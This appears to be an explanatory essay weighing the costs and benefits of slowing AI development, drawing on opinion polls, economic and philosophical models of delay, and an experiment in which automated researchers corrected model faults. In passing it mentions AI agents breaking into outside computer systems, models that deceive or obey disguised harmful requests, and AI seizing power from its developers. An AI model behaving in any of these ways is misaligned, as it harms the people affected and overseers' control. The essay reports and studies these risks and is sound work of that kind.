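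In the CBS poll, Americans wanted to slow AI development, and most also wanted the United States to develop it faster than China. These wishes are compatible if China slows down as well, or if the United States is so far ahead that it can slow down and still lead. But in Pew Research Center's survey, three times as many Americans said that China was ahead as said that the United States was, although many weren't sure. In the survey by America's New Majority Project, 74% did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement limiting AI. These figures come from separate samples, so it isn't clear how many people hold all of these opinions, but a government trying to follow public opinion would have trouble satisfying all of them.

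### Party and age

Democrats are usually more likely than Republicans to support slowing AI, though the gap varies widely. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. The gap was only nine points on the Sanders and Casar bill, which 72% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans supported. In Politico's American sample, Kamala Harris's 2024 voters chose the pause over continuing by 58% to 28%, and Trump voters by 44% to 40%. If about a third of the sample voted for Trump, the standard error of that four-point lead is about 3.5 points, so Trump voters are best described as evenly split.

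Napolitan News Service found that more Republicans (48%) than Democrats (42%) considered lightly regulated companies a bigger risk than strict regulation, the reverse of the usual pattern. CBS found that views did not closely follow party or age. Whether people expected AI to take jobs was a better predictor of pessimism, which suggests that at least some support for slowing AI comes from worries about work.

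The polls are less consistent on age. In the AP-NORC poll, 70% of people under 30 and 60% of people aged 60 and over said "too fast", according to Pointer. But in January 2026 Fox News had found that voters over 65 were more likely than voters under 30 to say the use of AI was moving too fast. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that younger adults were more divided than older ones in a May Economist/YouGov poll.

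Young people may have changed their minds during the year. Gallup (2026) found that 47% of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 36% in 2025. In an October 2026 poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, 65% of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of people aged 40 and over (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). But Fox asked about the use of AI and AP-NORC asked about its development, so the difference in questions could explain some of the apparent reversal.

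### Is this a September panic?

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, an American think tank that favours light regulation, told Politico that the results looked like a classic technology panic, with few harms today and a lot of fear about the future. He noted that in every country except Spain, at least a third of respondents had rarely or never used AI, and he expected experience to calm them. The timing supports his objection somewhat, because the interviews took place shortly after news of AI agents breaking into outside computer systems, resignations at the laboratories and warnings from their chief executives.

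Unease about the pace is older than that, however. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February 63% held that view, 19% were content with the pace, 2% said "too slowly" and 16% were not sure. In May, the Economist/YouGov figure for "too quickly" was 71%. AP-NORC's figure in late September was 64%, about the same as Pew's. Among people who gave a definite answer, AP-NORC's share was lower, at about 65% against Pew's 75%. Differences between the pollsters' methods could hide a modest rise, but the polls give no sign that the summer's events created the opinion.

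Americans' views of AI in general have worsened, according to Public First polls that asked the same question three years in a row, reported in *People around the world see a winner on AI* (2026). In 2024, 39% thought AI would make society better and 34% thought it would make society worse. The figures were 40% and 36% in 2025, and 31% and 40% in 2026.

Chilson's prediction about experience also fits badly with Gallup's observation that Generation Z adults have become more negative about AI even though they have adopted it. Using AI may still reassure some people. In the October poll for ABC and the Post, half of Americans said AI was good for them personally, while 42% said it was good for society. But people can find a chatbot useful at work and still think its makers should slow down.

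### What these answers are evidence of

Polls are fairly good evidence of what is politically possible. A politician who proposes some restraint on AI companies starts with the support of most of the public, including a large share of the other party. She should discount the 68%, though, because voters gave that answer before any campaign against the bill. Once opponents have spent money telling people about China and lost medical advances, support for a pause would probably be closer to Politico's 48%. Agreement in a survey also doesn't show that anyone would change their vote over the issue. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, so neither would obviously gain from taking up the issue. Pointer reports that members of both parties had proposed measures to regulate AI, but none was likely to advance soon, and Congress was in recess before the midterm elections.

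The same polls are weak evidence of whether slowing down would be good for humanity. In Politico's American sample, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, but most of those people have no way of estimating that risk, so the figure measures how worried they are. The Future of Life Institute tested people's knowledge and found that just under half could accurately assess AI's ability to deceive humans. Those with high scores were more likely to treat the risks as good reasons not to develop expert-level or superhuman AI. Knowledge may make people more cautious, but the quiz covered AI's dangerous abilities, so a high score may partly reflect having already heard the warnings.

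People who worry about AI don't always want to slow it. Since 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk and 48% chose a pause, at least 15% saw the risk but did not choose the pause, nearly a quarter of those who saw it. This pattern is stronger among AI researchers.

The public is entitled to a say on questions of value, such as how much danger to accept for better medicine or how much prosperity to give up for safety. But asking people whether AI development is "too fast or too slow" reveals very little about how they would make those tradeoffs. It would be more useful to ask whether they would accept a delay of a given length in exchange for a given reduction in risk.

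None of the results reported from these polls breaks down support for slowing AI by when people expect human-level AI. The closest result is from Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 51% of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected, but someone can be surprised by the pace and still think human-level AI is fifty years away. A pollster could test the link cheaply by telling a random half of respondents that many experts expect human-level AI by 2030, telling the other half that many expect it after 2045 (both are true), and then asking everyone the same question about a pause. Without a test like this, nobody can say whether the people who want to slow AI think the danger is close, or would want the same thing if it were decades away.

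## What a year of delay costs and what it would have to buy

Every delay has a break-even risk reduction, the fall in the probability of AI catastrophe that would exactly make up for what people lose by waiting. A delay is worth accepting if it lowers the probability by more than this. Philosophers and economists have built several models of this trade-off, and the break-even for a one-year delay ranges from a few percentage points to less than a millionth of a percentage point, depending on the assumptions.

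Much of that range comes from differences between ethical views. On a person-affecting view, the only interests that count are those of people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. Delay then does great harm, because some of those people will die during it when advanced AI might have saved them. A longtermist view also gives great weight to the many people who may live in the far future, so making sure they get to exist matters most.

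### If future generations count

*Astronomical Waste*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), opens with an apparent argument for haste. Bostrom assumed that a civilisation able to travel between stars could support ten billion people around each one. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has roughly ten trillion stars, so he estimated that each second of delay in settling it prevents more than ten trillion possible lives.

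But galaxies last for billions of years, so settling them a little late loses only a tiny fraction of the lives that extinction would. Ten million years is 1% of a billion years, so a delay that long loses about as many lives in expectation as one extra percentage point of extinction risk. Bostrom estimates that cutting the risk by one point would justify a delay of over ten million years. By that estimate, a one-year delay would be justified if it cut the risk by even one ten-millionth of a percentage point, so almost any pause that made AI at all safer would qualify.

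The argument holds only if the far future keeps most of its value. Bostrom thought his conclusion would hold under a mild discount on future welfare, but it would not hold under a constant discount of 3% a year. At that rate, a year's delay loses about 3% of the value of everything that comes after it, so it would have to reduce existential risk by roughly three percentage points to break even. Many philosophers reject such discounting because it makes a death in 2226 matter far less than a death today merely because it is later.

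### Surviving the wait

Delaying advanced AI gives researchers more time to make it safe, but it also prolongs our exposure to other dangers that AI might have reduced. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, divides existential risks into state risks and step risks. A state risk, such as nuclear war or an asteroid strike, builds up for as long as we are exposed to it. A step risk comes with a single event, such as the creation of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human minds. McAleese assumes that a safely built superintelligence could remove the other dangers, so each year of delay means another year of exposure to state risks.

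McAleese initially guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. He supposes that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, lowers this chance by about one percentage point a year. For the other dangers, he uses estimates from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, which puts the risk at about 1 in 1,000 per century each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and lower for natural disasters. Together these risks come to about 0.003 percentage points a year, roughly a three-hundredth of the yearly reduction from alignment research. If these were the only other dangers, McAleese writes, humanity could delay superintelligence for a thousand years without much extra risk.

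Other new technologies are more threatening. Ord's figures for engineered pandemics and other human-made dangers, including unforeseen ones, add up to about 8% this century, close to the 10% he gives to AI. McAleese concludes that faster AI might be safer overall if this total is higher than AI's, or rising. But comparing totals is misleading, because a one-year delay adds only the risk that falls in that year. Spread evenly over a century, 8% is about 0.08 percentage points a year, less than a tenth of the one-point reduction in risk McAleese expects from a year of alignment research. On his numbers, delay increases overall risk only if the dangerous technologies happen to arrive during it, or if the year's research achieves much less than he supposes. The second is quite possible, since the one-point figure is his rough estimate of a single year's progress, extended to later years. It is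 equivalent to supposing that the whole problem would take about fifty years to solve, and he calls it very uncertain.

Even on this way of counting, the best level of AI risk to accept is above zero. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs the same two dangers for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity to take. People who cared only about their own survival would rationally accept a higher risk.

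### If only people alive now count

Bostrom briefly discussed the person-affecting view in 2003, noting that someone who holds it has to balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe, and so should care more about speed. He calculates this tradeoff in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026). He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering dangerous surgery. The surgery might kill the patient immediately, but without it the disease will eventually be fatal.

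The simplest version of his model allows only two choices, launching superintelligence now or never. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. With it, he assumes, medicine holds everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching lengthens the average life whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, or x is below about 97%. That limit is so high almost entirely because of the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

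In his working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls it "clear" that we can expect to live longer if superintelligence comes reasonably soon. In the version on an online forum, he calls it "plausible", which is the better word because the result depends on medicine nobody has invented.

The next version lets people choose when to launch, as they could in practice. Safety research cuts the risk by a fixed proportion each year, while 2.5% of people die each year. Waiting is worthwhile as long as a year's research saves more expected life than that year's deaths take away. If m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ the death rate after a successful one, and k the rate at which the risk shrinks, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k). If the risk shrinks by 10% a year, that threshold is about 19%, which takes eight months to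 reach from a starting risk of 20%.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk starts at 5% | Starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Wait 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 13.8 years |
| 50% | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years |
| 90% | Wait 8 months | Wait 1.3 years | Wait 1.7 years | Wait 1.9 years |

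Each yearly fall is a proportion of the remaining risk, so a 10% fall reduces a 50% risk to 45%. Waits are short when research is very fast, because most of the risk is soon gone, and often when it is very slow, because waiting achieves so little. They are long when the speed of research is in between or the starting risk is very high.

These answers are also more trustworthy if safety research progresses quickly, because they then depend less on the model's other assumptions. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by only 1% a year, launching at once is best in the basic model. If people also discount future years of life at 3%, the best wait becomes 29 years, because the distant centuries they might gain now count for little. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, launching at once is best again. If people are also somewhat averse to gambling with the length of their lives,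 the best wait is 4.4 years. If the risk instead halves every year, the best waits in the same four versions are 3.9, 3.9, 3.2 and 3.6 years.

### Fast to the capability, then a pause

Bostrom's advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", comes from a version of the model with two stages. In the first, nobody has built AGI yet, so safety researchers have to work on weaker systems. In the second, AGI exists but nobody has deployed it widely, so researchers can study it directly and use it to help them. Bostrom assumes that this brings a burst of progress.

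One of his scenarios puts AGI five years away, with the risk falling by 5% a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% for five more years and 2% after that. The first 1.3 years after AGI arrives would remove almost half of the remaining risk. At the pre-AGI rate of 5% a year, research would take between twelve and thirteen years to do the same.

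If the risk starts at 20% and nobody can change when AGI arrives, the best plan in this scenario is to pause for about nine months after it arrives. If people can speed up its arrival, the best plan at the same starting risk is to skip the five-year wait, pause for 1.3 years once AGI exists, and deploy it 3.7 years before it would otherwise have arrived. Waiting before AGI exists loses as many lives as waiting equally long afterwards, but it improves safety much less.

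The rates are all assumptions, and the advice changes with them. With a starting risk of 50%, the best plan is again to deploy 3.7 years ahead of schedule. If both 5% rates are instead 10%, the best plan is to deploy only about eleven months ahead. The slogan also depends on whoever gets to AGI quickly still being able to stop. Bostrom says the leading developer is only a few months ahead, which is less than the 1.3 years the plan requires.

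Another version adds safety tests, which a dangerous system is more likely to fail. People then deploy soon if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, rather than choosing a date in advance. In the five-year scenario, with the starting risk unknown, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at deployment from 20% to 17%. Testing like this seems closer to how a sensible company would behave than any fixed delay, as long as the people in charge are willing to act on a failed test.

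A more basic problem is that Bostrom's simplification has people with an average of 40 years left die at a steady 2.5% a year. Most of them would die late, and only about 0.75% of the world's population actually dies each year, so the simplification more than triples the number of deaths during a short delay. If we put the actual rate into his formula and keep the 1,400 years, the best time to launch moves from eight months to about eleven years, when a risk that starts at 20% and shrinks by 10% a year has fallen to about 6%. (This is an illustration, and eleven years is somewhat too high because the people now alive would die faster as they aged.) The correction makes the case for launching almost at once much weaker, but the case against waiting for decades still holds.

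### Replies to Bostrom

In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as mostly a case for rushing, and calls such accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom argues that older people should generally prefer an earlier launch than younger people should, because they have less time to wait for a safer one. Haggstrom is 58, but he worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

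Other critics objected to the 97% figure. One argued that the same reasoning would justify killing 97% of humanity to extend the lives of the remaining 3%. Doing so would indeed raise average life expectancy, which is a good reason not to base policy on that average alone. In Bostrom's defence, the figure is only the point at which the average stops rising, later versions of his analysis account for people's reluctance to gamble with their lives, and he says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

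Some critics said that Bostrom had left out things that people alive now want, such as for their children to have happy lives and for the world not to end. Bostrom does discuss families, but he thinks that concern for the young and concern for the old roughly cancel out, since grandparents would accept some delay for their grandchildren's sake and grandchildren would accept some haste for their grandparents' sake. This doesn't cover the wish for humanity to continue, which many people have whether or not they have descendants. A person-affecting calculation that counts that wish comes somewhat closer to the longtermist one.

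Bostrom also concedes that effective anti-ageing treatments developed without AGI could make a much longer delay worthwhile. He calculates how much longer under various assumptions but, as one reader complained, never estimates how likely such treatments are. The complaint is fair, because far fewer people would die during a delay if they stopped dying of old age without AGI.

The paper lists over a dozen ways in which a pause could backfire. For example, it might come too early and discredit later ones, exempt the military, or become a permanent ban. A critic answered that most of these describe a pause that fails, so they aren't reasons to oppose one that succeeds. This is true, but governments have to choose among pauses they could carry out, and some of those would fail. Bostrom's own plan should be judged by the same standard, because a rush to AGI followed by a pause that never happens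 would be worse than either slowing down throughout or pausing as planned.

### Growth, longer lives and extinction

Economists usually count the benefits of AI as higher consumption. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk those benefits are worth. He finds that the answer depends mainly on γ (gamma), the curvature of utility, which measures how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare. When γ is 2 or more, welfare has a ceiling, however much the person consumes.

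In Jones's simpler model, AI raises consumption by 10% for every year we use it, and each year of use carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. At that ratio, a year of 10% growth is worth a risk of up to a sixth of 10%, or about 1.7%. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to further growth, and at some point it is best to stop using AI.

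When γ is 1, people should run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with 57% more consumption and a total risk of about 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should never start, whatever γ is, because 2% is more than 1.7%. Jones made up both yearly risk figures for illustration, but most people who worry about AI would have trouble saying which is closer to the truth.

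His other model has a single decision, to adopt AI or never adopt it, and all the danger comes at once. The table gives the highest extinction risk that would be worth accepting.

| Curvature (γ) | Growth rises from 2% to 10% a year | Consumption becomes infinite at once | Growth rises to 10% and the death rate halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

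With a γ of 2 or 3, even infinite wealth is worth only a small risk of extinction, because welfare is already fairly near the limit of what wealth can provide. But halving the death rate, which in this model doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, raises the acceptable risk to more than a quarter. That limit doesn't apply to extra years of life, which are, as Jones puts it, "in the same units" as the years that people would lose by going extinct.

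Jones prefers the results with γ above 1 and says much of the economics literature uses such values. If he is right, prosperity alone is a weak reason to take a large gamble on AI, and the argument for haste depends mostly on medicine. Bostrom's numbers depend on medicine too. His 97% comes from making lives 35 times as long, whereas Jones gets 29% (for a γ of 2) from doubling them.

In this model, the effect of caring more about the future depends on whether AI lengthens lives. If it doesn't, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the discount on future welfare disappears, much as *Astronomical Waste* implies. If AI does lengthen lives, the acceptable risk rises above 90% in Jones's example, because all future generations would live longer too. This gives longtermists a reason for haste only because the model's choice is between adopting AI now and never adopting it. A longtermist who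 could adopt the same AI ten years later, at a lower risk, would wait. Jones acknowledges that he leaves this option out, and that it may be best to delay until the risk can't go any lower.

*‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extended Jones's work to cover pausing. According to an August 2025 update, a coding error had produced some of the optimal pauses. With the corrected code, a pause is best in some settings where the original results had none, which is a reason to be wary of any single number from models like these.

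Spending on AI safety might reduce some of the same risks as a delay. Lecture slides by Jones (2025), *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, draw on a later paper of his, *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, which compares the problem with Covid-19, when countries gave up a lot of income to save lives. The paper uses the value people place on avoiding small risks of death. Jones concludes that even from a selfish perspective we are probably spending too little on AI safety. His earlier figures help explain why. If an American life is worth about $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, or two and a half years of average consumption. Where spending would reduce risk as much as a delay, it is probably the better choice, because nobody has to wait for new medicines. But some safety work takes time regardless of funding.

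### A worked break-even

The basic calculation for people alive now uses Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year, and a world population of about 8.2 billion. All other inputs here are illustrative assumptions, so the results are worked examples, not estimates.

If advanced AI, once it arrives safely, would prevent nearly all deaths, then a one-year delay would result in about 62 million deaths that AI could have prevented. An AI catastrophe would kill 8.2 billion people. The first number is about 0.75% of the second, so a year's delay benefits people now alive only if it cuts the probability of catastrophe by at least about 0.75 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.25%. A five-year delay would have to cut it by nearly four points. New medicines would take time to spread, but this hardly affects the result, because a one-year delay pushes the whole schedule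 back by a year.

If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, a year of delay would mean 6.2 million more deaths, and the break-even would fall to about 0.075 percentage points, or one chance in 1,300. If the people saved were also mostly old and gained ten years each, while the average person would lose 40 years in a catastrophe, the break-even would be about 0.02 points.

Counting only deaths leaves out AI's other benefits. Suppose AI lengthened nobody's life but made everyone's life twice as good. With 40 years left, each person would have the equivalent of 80 ordinary years ahead, and a year's delay would take away one of them. The break-even would be 1/80, or 1.25 percentage points. That is higher than the 0.75 points for ending nearly all deaths, so the break-even could exceed 0.75 for someone who expects enormous gains in everyday life. Jones's work is a reason for caution about gains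 of that size if they come mostly from higher incomes, at least in rich countries.

The figures also depend on the assumption that a 0.75% chance of everyone dying is as bad as the certain death of 0.75% of people. Each person faces the same risk either way, but many people feel that the first is worse, as Jones notes. Anyone who agrees should be willing to accept a delay in exchange for a smaller reduction in risk than the table gives.

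| What counts | Fall in risk that would repay a one-year delay |
|---|---|
| People alive now, in Bostrom's timing model, at a risk of 20% | About 1.9 percentage points |
| People alive now, if AI would prevent nearly all deaths | About 0.75 points |
| People alive now, if AI would prevent a tenth of deaths | About 0.075 points |
| The far future, with McAleese's state risks and other new technologies | About 0.08 points |
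| The far future, with his state risks only | About 0.003 points |
| The far future, counting only lost time | 0.0000001 points |

On a longtermist view, the lost time itself matters so little that the harm of delay comes almost entirely from the other dangers we would face in the meantime. If those dangers are as large as Ord's figures, a year of delay must lower the risk of AI catastrophe by about 0.08 percentage points to break even. The threshold is almost the same for someone who cares only about people now alive and expects AI to prevent a tenth of deaths. The two views can therefore be much closer than *Astronomical Waste* suggests. They differ most if advanced AI would greatly improve medicine but do little to protect us from pandemics and wars.

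These figures are for the loss from delaying advanced AI by a full year. A one-year halt might delay it by less if progress later catches up, and how much the halt reduces risk may depend on how soon human-level AI would otherwise arrive.

### The case for acceleration, and the longtermist reply

Some people who favour accelerating AI accept this kind of arithmetic and think it supports them. One advocate would gladly accept a year's delay to cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but would refuse a ten-year delay to cut it by one point, on the grounds that nearly a billion people would die in the meantime. (At today's rate it would be closer to 620 million.) If AI would end nearly all deaths, both judgements fit the person-affecting break-even. A year for ten points is about thirteen times better than break-even, and ten years for one point is more than seven times worse. A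 longtermist would disagree about the second trade. If other dangers add about 0.08 points of risk a year, a ten-year delay would add roughly 0.8 points and remove one, so it would just be worth making.

Advocates give two main reasons for setting the far future aside. The first is that nobody can predict it. Economists still argue about what a housing law will do in twenty years, so policies that place heavy burdens on people today for the sake of the next billion years deserve suspicion. The second is that the future might still have inhabitants if AI wiped us out, whereas an asteroid could leave a dead planet. Extinction would be a disaster for the eight billion people alive now, but the AI systems could go on to build a civilisation of their own and settle the galaxy.

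The longtermist can answer that extinction is an exception to the rule about prediction. The effects of a housing law fade or get lost among other causes, but extinction is permanent, and knowing that takes no forecasting skill. *Astronomical Waste* defines an existential risk as one that would either annihilate intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Replacing us with a civilisation of machines would meet the second part of that definition if the machines felt nothing or cared about nothing worthwhile, but might not if they led rich and happy lives. Nobody knows which is more likely, so the possibility of replacement makes an AI catastrophe somewhat less bad in expectation, but still worse than the deaths of people now alive. Lost time matters so little on this view that even a modest chance of the machines' future being worthless is enough to keep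 safety ahead of speed.

Another objection, which matters on either view, is that delay may not lower the risk at all. Advocates of acceleration point out that planes, lifts and anaesthetics became safe because people used them widely, found out what went wrong and fixed it. A pause would interrupt that process for AI. This is probably right for ordinary faults in AI systems, and Bostrom likewise expects researchers to learn most from the actual system. But engineers could learn from early plane crashes because the rest of the world survived them. AI engineers can likewise learn only from failures that humanity survives, and those may not show them how to prevent one that it wouldn't survive.

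## Why short timelines are said to favour slowing and long timelines speeding up

A common line of argument says that a year's delay lowers the risk of AI catastrophe a lot if human-level AI is close and very little if it is decades away. Step by step, it goes like this:

1. The risk of AI catastrophe depends on how much useful safety work people finish before human-level AI arrives.
2. If human-level AI is near, safety work is far behind, and one more year of it would lower the risk a lot.
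3. If human-level AI is far off, researchers will have decades to do the work anyway, and one more year would lower the risk only a little.
4. A year's delay costs about the same in both cases.
5. So people who expect human-level AI soon should want to slow down, and people who expect it late should not.
6. If human-level AI is far off, today's systems are not the dangerous ones, and faster progress now brings benefits sooner and gives people experience with AI.
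7. So people who expect human-level AI late should want to speed up.

It is hard to find anyone who defends all seven steps together, though each half has advocates. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, complained that people worried about extinction had spent about fifteen years trying to design a safe superintelligence while dismissing the idea of slowing down the dangerous kind. She argued that even a year or two could be valuable. One year gives humanity eight billion person-years, and people would need to use only a tiny part of them well. Relations between countries can improve in that time, and public opinion can change within weeks, as it did in February 2020 at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. She tentatively guessed that slowing AI is a good idea. Her argument supports the first two steps, but she does not tie it to an arrival date.

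To support the claim that long timelines favour speeding up, Grace quotes Nick Beckstead, who argued in 2015 that earlier AI could shorten the world's exposure to other catastrophes. Grace had not heard anyone say this recently. The argument applies equally to any arrival date, since getting AI a year sooner removes a year of exposure whether it arrives around 2030 or 2060. Long timelines matter to the argument only because of the third step, which implies that hurrying would add little AI risk. The point about experience resembles one in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which argues for releasing gradually more powerful systems so that society can learn from them while the stakes are still fairly low.

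### An illustrative risk curve

A simple formula shows how the arrival date could matter. Let the risk of catastrophe be

R(T) = 30% × e^(−T/15),

where T is the number of years until human-level AI arrives. The 30% and the 15 are invented for illustration. The risk would be 30% if human-level AI arrived today, and it halves for roughly every ten years that arrival is further away. Delaying arrival by a year changes T to T + 1, so it lowers the risk by R(T) − R(T + 1), which comes to about 1.93 × e^(−T/15) percentage points.

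| Years until arrival | Risk at arrival | Fall in risk from one more year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24.6% | 1.6 points |
| 10 | 15.4% | 1.0 points |
| 14 | 11.8% | 0.76 points |
| 20 | 7.9% | 0.51 points |
| 30 | 4.1% | 0.26 points |
| 44 | 1.6% | 0.10 points |

For someone who counts only people alive now, the break-even is 0.75 points, so delay is worthwhile only if human-level AI is less than about 14 years away. For a longtermist, the break-even from other existential risks is 0.1 points, rounded up, so delay is worthwhile if human-level AI is less than about 44 years away. Both would favour slowing down if they expected human-level AI in 2030, but only the longtermist would if they expected it in 2055.

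Past the cutoff, making AI arrive a year sooner gains more than it loses, so the argument supports speeding up as well as not slowing down. Taken literally, the curve implies that anyone who accepts the 0.75 figure should aim for arrival in about 15 years, whenever they otherwise expect it. For someone who expects human-level AI in three years, that would mean a twelve-year delay. Few supporters of a pause would know how to achieve that, so the formula is better for comparing dates than for choosing a policy.

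The cutoff also depends a lot on the starting risk. If the risk today were 10% instead of 30%, a year's delay would never lower it by 0.75 points, even if human-level AI were about to arrive. If it were 60%, the cutoff would be nearly 25 years away. Changing how quickly the risk falls can make the cutoff earlier, but not much later than 14 years. Replacing the 15 in the formula with 5 gives a cutoff of about ten years, because rapid research soon removes most of the risk. Replacing it with 50 means that delay is never worthwhile, because each year of research removes too little risk.

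If the risk doesn't fall with time, R(T) and R(T + 1) are equal, and a year's delay gains nothing at any date. Someone who thinks AI has a 30% chance of killing everyone, and that no amount of research will change this, has a reason to want it never built, but no reason to want it built a year later. Some opponents of a pause hold a milder version of this view. One puts the chance that AI directly causes human extinction in the next thirty years at about 4%, and doubts that a one-year pause would reduce it meaningfully, because good safety research depends on feedback from systems in real use. He could be right about that even if human-level AI is three years away. So the second step of the argument requires both a near date and research that makes progress during the delay.

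### Time now and time later

Every year counts the same on the curve. A year's delay in 2027 and a year's delay in 2040 both move arrival back by a year, so if the risk depended only on the total time available, people with long timelines could put off slowing down until they had a better idea of the date. Waiting may also be better because time could be worth much more close to AGI's arrival, when researchers have near-human systems to study and to help them, and when more people are probably working on the problem. This is the reasoning behind Bostrom's advice to pause after AGI arrives rather than before. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, writing for the Global Priorities Project, suggested that a slow "takeoff", a gradual rise from human-level AI to something far more powerful, could bring perhaps hundreds of times as much work on a good outcome as people had done before it.

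Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies AI takeoff, would choose an international pause in two years over one today. He guesses that a pause could do perhaps ten times as much good if it came when AI could help substantially with the problems people wanted to solve. He thinks a pause shortly after the release of GPT-4, which the Future of Life Institute proposed in its March 2023 letter, would have achieved almost nothing useful.

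If slowing AI now leaves less time later, whether a pause is worthwhile depends on how much later time is lost and how valuable that time is. Suppose, as an illustration, that a six-month pause now would speed up later progress and so take three months from the period when near-human systems exist. The pause would be worthwhile only if a month in that period were worth less than two months now. If Davidson's factor of ten applied, the pause would gain six months now but lose three later months that were worth thirty. If progress did not speed up after the pause, no later time would be lost and the objection would not apply.

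One safety researcher has made a fairly detailed case for a late pause of two years. It would start at about the point when AI could automate all safety work, and would hold general capability at that level while companies kept selling and applying AI. Without a pause, the researcher expects a fast takeoff to leave people only a few months at that stage, with perhaps 7% of the effort going to alignment. A pause could turn this into two years at perhaps 70%, about ten times as much of each. The researcher guesses that this would cut the risk of AI seizing power against its developers' wishes by a third to a half. By the researcher's figures, cutting the risk by one-fortieth would justify a year of delay for people alive now. A two-year pause would therefore need to cut it by one-twentieth, and the guessed cut is seven to ten times that.

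These are guesses, and the researcher admits that such a pause would be difficult to carry out. But they suggest that the speed of progress after human-level AI may matter more than the date it arrives. The same researcher would want no slowdown if the step from AI that can do AI research to AI far beyond human ability already looked likely to take much more than two and a half years. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2045 and superintelligence four months later would therefore have more reason to want this kind of pause, starting in 2045, than someone who expects human-level AI in 2028 and gradual progress over the following decade.

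### An experiment with automated safety researchers

There is now some evidence on whether AI can help with safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built automated researchers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and asked them to correct ten known faults in other models. The faults included deception, agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs, and obeying harmful requests disguised to get past the model's safeguards.

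Five automated researchers worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each researcher read a survey of earlier work and the others' latest results, proposed a training method, and had about 30 minutes on one chip to train a small model with it. A separate program scored the result on several tests of the fault, and disqualified any method that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

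For all ten faults, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on another test that the automated researchers had never seen. The gains held up when Chen and colleagues tried the methods they had selected on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also asked 28 people, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each proposing a method. The human proposals covered seven of the ten faults, and on all seven the best automated method beat the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours. An automated researcher cost about $4 an hour, and the people earned $150.

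As Chen and colleagues say, this is not a direct comparison. The people could not test and revise their ideas, while the automated score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. Stronger researchers with more time might also have done better. Two of the three authors have ties to Anthropic, which would like its models to be good at this. Even if the people would have won a fair contest, an assistant that produces useful methods at a small fraction of the price could speed up the work a great deal.

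During a late pause, a company would need to use a model it already has to make a stronger successor safe. Another of their tests is closer to this situation. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, the best attempt scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The audit covered only the ten faults, so similar scores do not mean that the two versions are equally safe.

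The result supports the claim that a month of safety research is worth more when researchers have better AI. It also weakens the case for waiting, because AI can already provide some of the help it couldn't in 2023. In a 2027 pause, researchers would at least have AI assistants that can run experiments.

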